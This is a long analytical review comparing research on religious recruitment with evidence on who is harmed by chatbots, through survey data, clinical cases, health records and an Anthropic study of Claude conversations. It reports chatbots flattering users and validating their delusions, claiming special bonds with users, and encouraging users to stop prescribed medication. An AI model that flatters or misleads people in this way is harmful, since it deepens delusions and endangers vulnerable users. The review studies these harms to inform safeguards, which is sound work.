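Zinnbauer and Pargament conclude that a person's own view of their situation matters more than the number of stressful events. If they are right, a safeguard triggered by job losses and house moves would work less well than one triggered by distress. Crisis-based protection usually covers both stressful events and distress, and this finding is a reason to treat them separately.

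The table also shows why relying on memory is a problem. Compared with the other students, those who had changed remembered their past selves as worse and rated their present selves as better. Real improvement would produce this pattern, but so would the habit of telling one's life as a story of rescue. Some of the students who had changed were also recalling a period more than two years earlier, while the comparison group had to think back only a few months.

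Zinnbauer and Pargament defend the use of hindsight with the example of an executive on a leadership course. She rates herself as average beforehand, then learns what good leadership involves and realises she had been well below average, so her later rating of her old self is more accurate. This reasoning is fair for self-knowledge or spirituality, but it is harder to see why a conversion would improve anyone's memory of how stressed they had been.

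The finding on events is not conclusive either. Students rated how intense each experience had been, so the inventory partly measured feelings too. Groups of 40 or 50 are also too small to reveal a modest difference. The study left out ten converts who had changed denomination, the people most like recruits to a new group.

The interviews show that a comparison of converts and non-converts can depend heavily on how conversion is defined. One young man became close to God after a friend from his high school track team died, but he counts as a non-convert. A student who counts as a convert mentioned no loss. That student had been frightened by the Book of Revelation, went to see a minister the next day and accepted Christ. Comparing only these two people would suggest that bereavement prevents conversion.

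### Attachment, personality and psychiatric history

Research on lasting traits has produced mixed results, partly because "personality" can mean many things. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed the previous eight years of research and found little evidence that people who join new religions are abnormally weak or pathetic. Psychological tests comparing converts and former members with the general population had mostly failed to show that they were. Zinnbauer and Pargament likewise cite a 1965 study that found no correlation between conversion and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low.

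But in an earlier study by Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues (1979), *The "Moonies"*, members of the Unification Church scored below people of the same age and sex on general well-being. The study gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members. They also recalled significantly more distress from before they converted. About 30% had sought professional help for emotional problems, and 6% had been hospitalized for them.

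These results are compatible with Barker's review if "abnormally weak" means seriously ill, since most members had no history of serious illness. Group-based protection that required a past psychiatric hospital stay would have missed 94% of them. But nearly a third had sought help, so the results do not show that psychiatric history is irrelevant. Galanter and colleagues questioned people who were already members, so they could not show how many troubled people had encountered the church and not joined.

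Two comparisons of families from the 1980s had different results. *Family Environment as a Factor in Vulnerability* compares 35 families with a child who was or had been in a cult with 35 families from community centres and churches around New York. The cult families scored higher on independence, but the groups did not differ on the other nine measures of family life. The cult families came from the convention of a support group for parents worried about cults, so they are unlikely to be typical. In the other comparison, young people who joined cults had changed colleges more often and were more likely to have suffered a major loss beforehand. They also had more experience of psychotherapy, so it is hard to attribute their joining to the loss alone.

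The most consistent finding on lasting traits is about attachment, the pattern of trust or wariness that a child develops towards its parents and may carry into later relationships. Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver reported in 1990 that people who remembered a distant, insecure relationship with their mothers were more likely to have had a sudden conversion. Pehr Granqvist and Kirkpatrick later pooled the available studies, covering roughly 1,500 people, in *Religious Conversion and Perceived Childhood Attachment* (2004). Sudden converts recalled less secure childhoods than either non-converts or people whose faith had grown gradually. These findings also rely on memory, and most people with insecure childhoods never convert suddenly.

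Coralie Buxant, Vassilis Saroglou and colleagues (2007) studied members of several new religious movements in Belgium. Compared with the general population, the members had a higher need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. They also recalled less secure relationships with their parents, though as adults they did not seem especially depressed or insecure. Because they completed the questionnaire after joining, their preference for certainty may have drawn them to a strict religion or may have developed from belonging to one.

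Despite such findings, people still repeat that circumstances matter and prior illness does not. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, a survey of Italian psychologists, makes a careful version of the claim. It denies that "all individuals who join abusive groups" were already ill, a view hardly anyone holds, and attributes joining to "situational vulnerabilities" combined with a warm welcome. But its list of situational vulnerabilities includes a tendency towards emotional dependency, which seems more like a personality trait, and family conflict, which can last for decades. Situations are bound to predict joining better if enough lasting traits are counted among them.

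Vulnerability of either kind may also be the wrong place to start. In an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, a researcher with nearly two decades of experience of minority religions writes that joiners often say they are motivated by ideals. They want to improve the world, and the group gives them a part in doing so. Vegetarians, for example, are drawn to groups that teach the sanctity of animal life. Most people whom a group would suit still do not join.

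### Measuring people before they change

Two newer studies avoid much of the problem of faulty memory because the researchers had already questioned people before their lives were disrupted. Both offer evidence on whether disruption makes people more religious, though neither is about joining a sect.

*Faith after an Earthquake* (2012), by Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia, used a survey that questioned the same New Zealanders in 2009 and 2011. Between the two rounds, in February 2011, an earthquake devastated Christchurch and killed 185 people. Religious faith rose among those affected and declined in the rest of the country. This is unusually good evidence that disruption itself can change belief, because people's personalities might lead to a divorce or a dismissal but cannot cause an earthquake. Still, most people in the affected area did not change their religion. An earthquake also tends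 to bring neighbours together, whereas the man who loses his job and his partner goes through it alone.

Granqvist and Berit Hagekull followed Swedish adolescents for about fifteen months in *Longitudinal Predictions of Religious Change in Adolescence* (2003). They recorded how secure each adolescent's attachments were and whether the adolescent had started or ended a romantic relationship during that time. Insecure adolescents tended to become more religious after a break-up, but secure adolescents did not.

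The Swedish result is what we would expect from Luna's account of layers and triggers, and it suggests that disruption and personality should not be treated as rival explanations. A break-up might seem to have little effect on average because it affects some people a good deal and others hardly at all. The study is small and concerns ordinary changes in religiousness among teenagers, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact pattern. But it directly tests how disruption and personality combine, which none of the studies of new religions did.

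### Freedom Summer and violent extremism

Research on political movements has an advantage over most research on religion because some movements kept their application forms. In the summer of 1964, civil rights organisations brought hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered at the start of the summer. The sociologist Doug McAdam found the applications, and in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) he compared 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew.

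McAdam introduced the term "biographical availability" for a lack of commitments, such as a full-time job, a marriage or children, that would give someone more to lose by taking part. Most applicants were students with few such commitments, so availability helps to explain who applied, but it explains much less about who went. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers than those who withdrew. Those who withdrew seemed to believe in the cause just as strongly.

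A turning point such as losing a job or a partner can also increase biographical availability, because it leaves a person with more free time and fewer people to answer to. But the Freedom Summer volunteers were busy, well-connected students with a free summer, and they were not in crisis. Someone who starts talking to a chatbot for hours after being made redundant may be doing so partly because they have little else to do, whether or not they are distressed.

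The evidence on violent extremism counts even more against the claim that circumstances are better predictors than traits. Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many studies in *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors for Radicalization Outcomes*. Sociodemographic characteristics had the smallest associations with radicalisation. Experiences and attitudes had larger ones, and the largest were for psychological factors and for traits that criminologists associate with ordinary crime, such as low self-control and thrill-seeking.

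This is roughly the opposite of the pattern that Lofland and Stark proposed, but the surveys are a limited test of it. Being unemployed is different from having just lost a job, and most of the surveys did not record recent upheavals in any detail. Many also measured traits and radical attitudes in the same questionnaire, so they cannot show which came first. A later review by the same team separates radical attitudes from intentions and behaviour. This matters because most people with extreme opinions never act on them, so a factor that predicts the opinions may not help predict violence.

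### Whether disruption predicts better than personality

No study of a new religious movement has measured recent disruption and personality in a large number of people before they met the group and then tracked who joined, so the claim that disruption is the better predictor is unproven. In existing comparisons, general tests of personality and mental health poorly distinguish people who join new religions from people who don't, and so do counts of stressful events. Feelings of distress distinguish them somewhat better, at least as converts remember those feelings.

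Relationships have the best record as predictors. Guests with weak outside ties were more likely to join in Galanter's study, and students with ties to other volunteers were more likely to go to Mississippi. In both studies, people gave this information before they decided. Outside ties probably matter most for groups that cut members off from other people, as in Greil and Rudy's comparison. For violent extremism, traits such as low self-control appear to be better predictors than social position.

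The recruitment research offers weak support for chatbot safeguards that watch for life events and somewhat stronger support for ones that notice distress and isolation. It gives no good reason to ignore lasting traits, because the Swedish adolescents' response to a break-up depended on those traits.

These studies also looked for factors that predict who joins a religion, and joining is not in itself a harm. Zinnbauer and Pargament's converts reported higher self-esteem afterwards, and most of Barker's recruits left without anyone rescuing them. A lonely man may be better off for joining a church, but probably not for coming to believe that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. Loneliness could precede either, so a factor that predicts who joins need not predict who gets hurt.

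## Who reports being harmed by chatbots

People who say a chatbot has harmed them provide more direct evidence about who gets hurt. Some have turned to the Human Line Project, a non-profit in Montreal. According to Michigan Public (2026), its support group began as a handful of people chatting on Reddit and grew to around 200 members. Some members are recovering from their own delusional spirals, and others are friends or relatives of someone who went through one.

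Between August 2025 and February 2026, the organisation gathered accounts of harm through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. After they removed duplicates and answers with too little detail, 185 accounts remained, 95 from affected people and 90 second-hand, mostly from close relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians read each account and recorded whether each feature was present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. The published percentages count only features marked as present.

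The clinicians found delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%). In nearly half of these, the person believed the AI was conscious, and in nearly half the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine of the 185 people had gone into hospital, and four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. The median age was 35, and only 13 people were under 18. The accounts were often brief, and the raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

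### Earlier diagnoses

Morrin and colleagues report a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4% of the accounts. It would be easy to conclude that two thirds of the people harmed had none, and that a safeguard tied to diagnosis would have missed them. But the first-hand and second-hand accounts differ too much to be pooled in this way:

| Feature marked as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | All (185) |
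|---|---|---|---|
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | 32.4% |
| Previous psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 44.9% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 33.0% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% | 16.8% |

According to a footnote, the second-hand survey had no question about previous diagnoses, which explains much of the gap in the first row. The 8.9% counts only the eight people whose diagnosis a relative or friend happened to mention. Across all 185 accounts, the share with a diagnosis could range from 32%, if none of the other 82 people had one, to 77%, if all of them did.

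The first-hand figure is more useful because the footnote implies that affected people were asked. Of the 95, 52 reported a diagnosis. The other 43 may have had no diagnosis or may not have mentioned one, and nobody checked medical records. The survey therefore cannot show that most harmed users were undiagnosed, and the first-hand reports weakly suggest that most had a diagnosis.

The effect of group-based protection depends heavily on which diagnoses it includes. A safeguard for people with psychotic disorders would have covered fewer than one in ten of the people who wrote in about themselves. Extending it to any psychiatric diagnosis would have covered more than half, but it would also apply to many users who have had depression or anxiety and have no trouble with chatbots.

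The raters suspected a first episode of a new mental illness in 44.9% of accounts. This is weak evidence that chatbots cause illness in healthy people, because someone who has been treated for anxiety for years can still become psychotic for the first time. The raters also agreed poorly on this item (kappa 0.35), and they suspected first episodes much more often in the second-hand accounts, which had the least information about earlier illness.

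It is hard to say which way self-selection distorts these figures. The family of a man with long-standing schizophrenia may put a relapse down to his illness and never look for a group concerned with AI, while a family with no experience of such illness will be more inclined to suspect the chatbot. That would make earlier illness look rarer than it is. But someone who already has a psychiatrist may find it easier to recognise what happened and write about it.

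### Whether a crisis came first

The survey provides even less information about whether these people had recently been through a crisis. None of the 13 items on the second-hand form covered what had been going on in the person's life beforehand. The form listed job loss, divorce and isolation as types of harm, so a man's relatives might tick the same box whether he lost his job shortly before he started talking to a chatbot or was fired because he had been up all night with one.

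The published results include no measure of earlier life events for either set of accounts. They do cover employment, but the raters could establish it for only 53 of the 185 people, of whom 47 had a job and six did not. Many of the other 132 could easily have lost a job recently.

Isolation has the same problem. Morrin and colleagues list it as an outcome, and the second-hand form included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. That probably explains part of the difference between the 84.4% of second-hand accounts and the 30.5% of first-hand accounts that reported it. Relatives are also the people most likely to notice withdrawal, since the person is partly withdrawing from them. Some users may have been lonely to begin with, as 30 of the 95 first-hand accounts gave companionship as a reason for using the chatbot,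 but people who have friends can also want company.

Weak outside ties are probably sometimes a result of heavy use or of illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how chatbot risks develop over time, lists withdrawal from human contact and disrupted sleep among the less obvious harms, which may precede marked destabilisation. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already withdrawn and receiving what he took to be coded messages when he came to a clinic for first-episode psychosis. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot later, during treatment. His isolation could have drawn him to the chatbot, which could then have made the isolation worse.

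If isolation usually follows heavy use, a safeguard that looks for isolation can still identify people who need help, but later than its designers might hope.

The dates in the survey also suggest that changes in the product may explain the harm better than changes in users' lives. Among the 86 accounts with a usable date, harm most often began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic, and it also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. A cluster of cases after a product change would favour universal protection. However, more people were using chatbots by then, and the survey form opened in August 2025, so it was likely to attract recent cases.

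### Three cases in detail

Individual cases give a better idea of the order of events. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models operate, but had never used a chatbot. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she was treated at the university's hospital in San Francisco. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for diagnosed depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had no history of psychosis or mania.

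After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, a woman began using GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. By the end of another sleepless night, it had told her that she was not crazy. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

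A safeguard for people with psychotic disorders would not have covered her, though one for people with any psychiatric diagnosis would have. A search for recent life events would probably have found nothing, because she had a job and the bereavement was three years old. The warning signs were the lost sleep, the hours of continuous use and what she was typing. Crisis-based protection could have responded to those, but it would have had to do so within a day or two.

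Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while flying, she again came to believe she was in touch with her brother. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she had found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say these delusions arose largely without its encouragement. A crisis flag that lapsed once she seemed well could have been gone by this point, but her history of psychosis was now a lasting reason for extra care. The relapse also makes it harder to know how much the chatbot had contributed to her first delusions.

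*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. Safeguards that look for diagnosed vulnerable groups would have missed him. He took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights while he talked to ChatGPT about his spiritual awakening. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". He at first refused the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, citing advice from the chatbot.

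He was under stress at work, owed money from gambling and was still affected by the death of a parent a few years before. These problems had been building for some time, so it is debatable whether they amount to a turning point. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and regard any contribution from the chatbot as speculative. He also had strong ties to other people, though by his own account he had started ignoring the advice of family, friends and doctors as he grew attached to the chatbot. These ties did not stop the delusions from developing, but his partner and a friend took him to the emergency department within about a week.

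Sophie Rottenberg had suicidal thoughts but no reported delusions. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she left her job as a health policy analyst in Washington in 2024, at 28 or 29, and spent the summer travelling. By the autumn she was looking for work, sleeping badly and feeling anxious, which her parents attributed to the job search. At Thanksgiving she used the word depression for the first time, and in February 2025 she died by suicide. Months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry.

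Rottenberg was between jobs, which would count as a turning point in the broad sense that Lofland and Stark used. But she had chosen the break, and many people look for work after a summer off, so a safeguard triggered by her employment status would have had little evidence of a crisis. She did not obviously lack outside ties either, since she had attentive parents, a close friend and a human therapist, but none of them knew she was suicidal. A safeguard that looked for expressed distress would have had far more evidence, because she was describing her distress to the chatbot. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called it.

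### Fourteen published cases

Picking three cases makes it easy to find support for any view. A somewhat wider selection comes from Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, who collected 40 sources on chatbot-related delusions in order to create simulated users for an experiment. Their appendix summarises 14 of the cases, drawn from news stories, court filings and clinical reports, and has a column for each person's "baseline vulnerability". Sorted by what that column contains, they come out as follows:

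| Baseline vulnerability reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A named psychiatric illness, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression | 6 |
| Mental illness or treatment, described less exactly | 3 |
| Autism, with no earlier psychiatric incidents | 1 |
| A break-up, with no psychiatric history reported | 1 |
| None | 3 |
| Clearly both a diagnosis and a recent disruption | 0 |

The appendix lists a lasting condition or a history of treatment for ten of the 14 people, and a recent disruption for only one. These counts are weak evidence for group-based protection because the appendix has no column for life events, and the label "baseline" suggests lasting attributes. Recent circumstances tend to appear in the case summaries instead. Three summaries mention severe lack of sleep, including those of the woman in San Francisco and an autistic man who exchanged more than 1,400 messages in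 48 hours. Aquilina and colleagues also chose the 14 to illustrate a range of cases, so the proportions would mean little even if the column were complete.

The one man with a break-up appears to be Eugene Torres, whom Osler cites as having no history of mental illness. According to the summary, the chatbot advised him to stop taking prescribed medication, but the table does not list what the medication was for. Augustin and colleagues warn that most published cases include no structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether an illness is new or had existed undiagnosed. Pierre and colleagues add that a careful clinical history might have revealed mild or undetected problems in some of the people whom the news media described as previously well.

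*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. The person's psychiatric history was unknown or unreported in 38 articles. Twelve articles reported a psychiatric history, four implied one, eight said there was none, and the coders left the item blank for the other nine. Only four articles acknowledged any alternative explanation. Many of the articles were about lawsuits, where a family has reason to emphasise how well the person had been. Of the three people in the appendix with no reported vulnerability, two are teenagers whose cases come from their parents' court filings.

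Minors also feature more often in the news, appearing in 21 of the 71 articles (30%) compared with 7% of the Human Line accounts. Nineteen of those 21 articles concern a death. A young person's suicide is more likely to lead to a lawsuit and a news story than an adult's stay in hospital, so news coverage probably overstates the share of harmed users who are minors. The worst harm to minors may still deserve special protection, but that argument rests on the severity of the harm and on how society treats children.

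One of the 14 cases closely resembles the earlier example of the woman with schizophrenia. A relative told a journalist that a woman whose illness had been well controlled for years stopped taking her medication after ChatGPT told her she was not schizophrenic. The summary mentions no crisis beforehand. A safeguard that waited for signs of a relapse would have done nothing when she most needed it. Group-based protection could have helped if she had told the chatbot her diagnosis, as she presumably did. A rule against encouraging any user to stop prescribed medication could also have helped, and it would not require anyone to find out who has a diagnosis. Chatbots reportedly encouraged users to stop their medication in three of the 14 cases.

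Larger totals in the literature can be misleading. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, name psychiatric history, substance use and lack of sleep as common factors across 35 "reported instances". But these instances include opinion pieces, a survey of Chinese students and Chung and colleagues' review of news articles, so they are not 35 patients.

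### Danish and American health records

Health records avoid some of these problems because clinicians write them for other purposes and usually know the patient's history. A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

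Everyone in the Danish study was already a psychiatric patient, so it cannot show how often people without a psychiatric history come to harm. It also cannot give a rate for patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard expects that many more cases went undetected. He also thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbot use risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and it is reasonable for a doctor to advise these patients to be cautious. It is harder to justify a company restricting every user with one of these diagnoses, since nearly as many patients in the study seemed to be using chatbots constructively as harmfully.

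The American records study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, is more useful for this purpose because it has comparison groups. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. They divided these patients into those whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, those who used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

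| History | Psychosis worsened (28) | Neutral use (17) | Delusions about AI only (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) | 22 (79%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

Among people with psychosis, a first episode was significantly more common in those whom chatbots seemed to harm than in either of the other groups. Earlier treatment and hospital stays did not differ significantly between the groups, so a long psychiatric record did not distinguish the people who seemed to be harmed. First episodes may be more common in this group partly because doctors look harder for a cause when someone becomes psychotic for the first time.

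Most patients in their first episode had already had contact with psychiatry. At least 13 of the 17 must have received outpatient treatment before, even if all 11 of the other patients in the group had too. A safeguard based on any history of treatment would therefore have covered most of these patients, while one based on a known psychotic disorder would have missed most of them. The study may exaggerate this advantage because it included only people receiving mental health care at one centre. It did not record whether any of them had recently lost a job or a partner.

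### Religious recruits and chatbot users

The evidence on chatbot harm is at about the stage that research on religious recruitment had reached before Barker and Galanter began following workshop guests. It comes mostly from people who were harmed and described their lives afterwards. The Human Line accounts resemble the study of cult families whose subjects came from a support group for worried parents. The sources are not independent, because *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also obtained some of its conversations through the Human Line Project. Barker could count the 900 or so guests who went home, but no comparable study has tracked people who talk to a chatbot every night after losing a job and come to no harm. No published interview study of affected users appears to include life histories as full as those Lofland and Stark collected.

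The two literatures overlap most on intensive interaction and bonds, the parts of Lofland and Stark's model that were best supported in other studies of conversion. In a fifth of the first-hand accounts, the user said the chatbot had claimed a special connection with them. Raters found intensive use in only 22.7% of all the accounts, but they counted only use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. Heavy use is harder to interpret here than in a religious commune, because people who are becoming manic sleep little and talk a lot. The hours spent with a chatbot may be an early symptom as well as a cause.

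Outside ties seem to matter with both sects and chatbots, mainly when the people close to someone know what is happening. Miss Lee's German convert hid his new faith from his mother for months, and Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone except ChatGPT. But recruits to a sect usually disappear to meetings or move into a shared house, which their families can notice and object to. A person typing on a phone may give no such sign. Every second-hand account in the survey came from somebody who cared enough to write it, so these users were harmed despite having at least one outside tie.

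Turning points have a less obvious role for chatbot users. In Lofland and Stark's model, a turning point frees someone to take up something new just as they meet the group. Most chatbot users don't need to be freed in this way. The median length of use was 12 months in the Human Line accounts that gave one, and the man who took psilocybin had used AI at home and at work for years. A lost job or a sleepless week could still change how someone uses a chatbot they already use. Few of these users were religious seekers. Only five of the 185 accounts gave religion or spirituality as a reason for using the chatbot, although religious or mystical themes were fairly common in the delusions that followed.

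The comparison is weakest for psychosis. Conversions to Miss Lee's group took weeks or months and left most people able to hold a job. The woman in San Francisco was in hospital within days of her first conversation, after losing sleep while taking a stimulant. Research on psychosis is a better guide to risks like these than research on sects. The recruitment studies are probably more relevant to users who become dependent on a chatbot without becoming psychotic. The survey contains 24 accounts of compulsive use and 15 of romantic attachment, some of which overlap with delusions. In such cases, gradually forming a bond and losing other company are a large part of the harm.

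## Signals of crisis in Claude conversations and chat logs

Relatives and doctors can look back over months of someone's life, but a chatbot company has only what the person types, when and how often. Crisis-based protection can work only if that is enough to recognise a crisis. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tried to measure something close to this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

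Their main interest was in what they call disempowerment, which happens when an assistant leaves people with false beliefs, moral judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. A single conversation rarely reveals whether this has happened, so they mostly rated the potential for it. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's theory about a government plot creates a severe potential for distorting that user's view of reality. They also rated four amplifying factors, which may make harm likelier without being harm themselves:

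- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation;
- attachment, a strong emotional bond with the chatbot, for example as a romantic partner;
- authority projection, which means treating the chatbot's judgement as superior to one's own;
- reliance and dependency, when someone has trouble getting through the day without the chatbot.

The rating had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, about 7% of the total.
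2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each remaining conversation and rated it none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, one for each of the three kinds of disempowerment and one for each amplifying factor.
3. If the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.
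4. The model wrote short descriptions of the behaviour it had found, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

Nobody at Anthropic read the conversations in this sample, which protects users' privacy but makes the results depend on how well the models applied the scales.

### The vulnerability scale

Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions they gave the model. For vulnerability, each level comes with several invented examples:

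| Level | Description | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with adequate support and manageable stress | A person who has managed type 1 diabetes for about 15 years |
| Mild | Minor to moderate stress, but coping well and with support | A break-up three weeks ago; the user is seeing friends and taking up climbing |
| Moderate | Acute distress, "major life disruption" or impaired decision-making | A parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukaemia |
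| Severe | Acute crisis, near-total isolation or immediate danger | A user who has not left home for two weeks and thinks about self-harm |

For adults, this scale is close to crisis-based protection. A well-managed chronic condition does not count as vulnerability, so the woman with schizophrenia who has been well for eight years would be rated "none" even if she mentioned her diagnosis. The man who lost his job and then his partner would probably be rated "moderate", because several sources of stress at once raise the level. If he mentioned only the job and seemed to be coping, he might be rated "mild".

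The scale depends partly on group membership, since being under 18 typically raises the rating by one level. Ordinary worries about college applications, for example, count as mild vulnerability in a 16-year-old. One set of instructions can evidently take both distress and group membership into account.

The instructions also give more weight to a person's distress than to the events behind it, which fits Zinnbauer and Pargament's finding on perceived stress. But the model may infer significant distress from an event the user mentions, such as a relative's serious illness, even if the user does not express any. Some statements are almost enough on their own to determine the rating. Suicidal thoughts count as severe, even passive ones such as wishing not to be alive, and so do ongoing physical abuse and an active eating disorder.

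In Sharma and colleagues' sample, about one conversation in 300, or around 5,000, was rated severe for vulnerability. Moderate and severe cases together came to 31,222 conversations, or about 2%. A safeguard that began at the moderate level, which includes major life disruption, would apply to roughly six times as many conversations as one limited to severe cases.

Social and relationship problems were the most common source of vulnerability in these conversations, followed by mental health problems. Most of the users had partial support from other people, such as a therapist from whom they hid some symptoms. Strong support was more common than none. As with Sophie Rottenberg, the people around a user did not always know about the crisis. A safeguard that looked only for users with nobody in their lives would miss most of this group.

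### Vulnerability, attachment and signs of actual harm

The potential for disempowerment rose with each level of vulnerability. All four amplifying factors were associated with it, though the pattern was clearest for vulnerability and reliance.

Sharma and colleagues then checked how often conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential showed signs that disempowerment had actually happened. These signs became more common as each factor became more severe, and the association was strongest for attachment and authority projection. In some of these conversations, users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements based on beliefs that Claude had validated. In others, they had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and regretted it, a regret expressed in one summary with the phrase "it wasn't me".

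If this pattern is right, how someone relates to a chatbot may be a better warning sign than what has gone wrong in their life. This would also fit the recruitment research, which found stronger evidence for bonds than for turning points. Neither attachment nor authority projection is a crisis or a lasting attribute, so crisis-based and group-based protection could both miss them. Universal protection might do better, for example by training a chatbot not to act as anyone's spouse or spiritual master.

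This comparison is based on few cases, however. Signs of actual distortion of reality appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted actions in 0.018%, which together come to about 1,000 conversations at most. The model detected no cases of a user regretting a moral judgement taken from Claude. These rates are probably too low, because people may regret a message days later without returning to tell the chatbot, or never realise that a belief is false.

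### How far to trust the ratings

The association between vulnerability and potential harm comes partly from how the scales are written. Sharma and colleagues define vulnerability as a state that makes someone more susceptible to harm or disempowerment through AI, so a model that sees a user being misled has some reason to rate that user as vulnerable. The scale for distortion of reality also treats a mental health crisis as a high-stakes situation, so the same flattering answer should get a more severe rating there. A suicidal user can therefore raise both scores, even if Claude replies as it would to anyone else.

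The measure of actual harm has a similar overlap. Regretted actions include using the chatbot itself, as when a user writes that they keep coming back although they know they should not. People who are attached to a chatbot or dependent on it are the most likely to write this, so some of the association between actual harm and attachment may come from counting the same sentence twice.

Claude Opus 4.5 made all these judgements, so its overall impression of a conversation could have affected several ratings. For example, a disturbing conversation may have received higher ratings on every measure. Having different models or people rate the user's state and the chatbot's behaviour separately would help. But people in distress also tend to discuss different topics, which this would not correct for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment,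 compared with less than 1% of those on software. Vulnerable users may score higher partly because they talk more about relationships and less about software.

The accuracy figures are also less reassuring than they look. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with one human rater's on 50 conversations and seven scales, making 350 comparisons. The ratings matched exactly in 260 cases (74%), were one level apart in 77, and were further apart in 13. The model was therefore within one level of the human 96% of the time. But the scales have only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would always be within one level of the human's rating unless that rating was "severe".

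If protection starts at "moderate", an error of just one level, confusing "mild" with "moderate", changes whether the safeguard intervenes. The 50 conversations also included a much higher share of severe cases than ordinary traffic does, so they cannot show how often the model would wrongly flag ordinary users, which largely determines the positive predictive value.

The initial screening also caused some errors. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 9% of those that the large model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one amplifying factor. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise. Their finding that severe vulnerability is uncommon but far from negligible is probably reliable, though the exact figure of one in 300 isn't.

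The model also read each conversation in isolation, which is a more basic limit. Someone in crisis may start several conversations in a day, so one in 300 conversations does not mean one in 300 people. The man who has lost his job might describe his situation on Monday night and ask only for a pasta recipe on Tuesday. The model would rate the second conversation "none", although nothing in his life had changed. It also could not tell whether a sad message was unusual for the person who wrote it.

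### What 19 people wrote

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers far fewer people but much more of what each one wrote. The researchers obtained logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The longest log has 121,415 messages over 583 days, an average of about 208 a day from the user and chatbot together.

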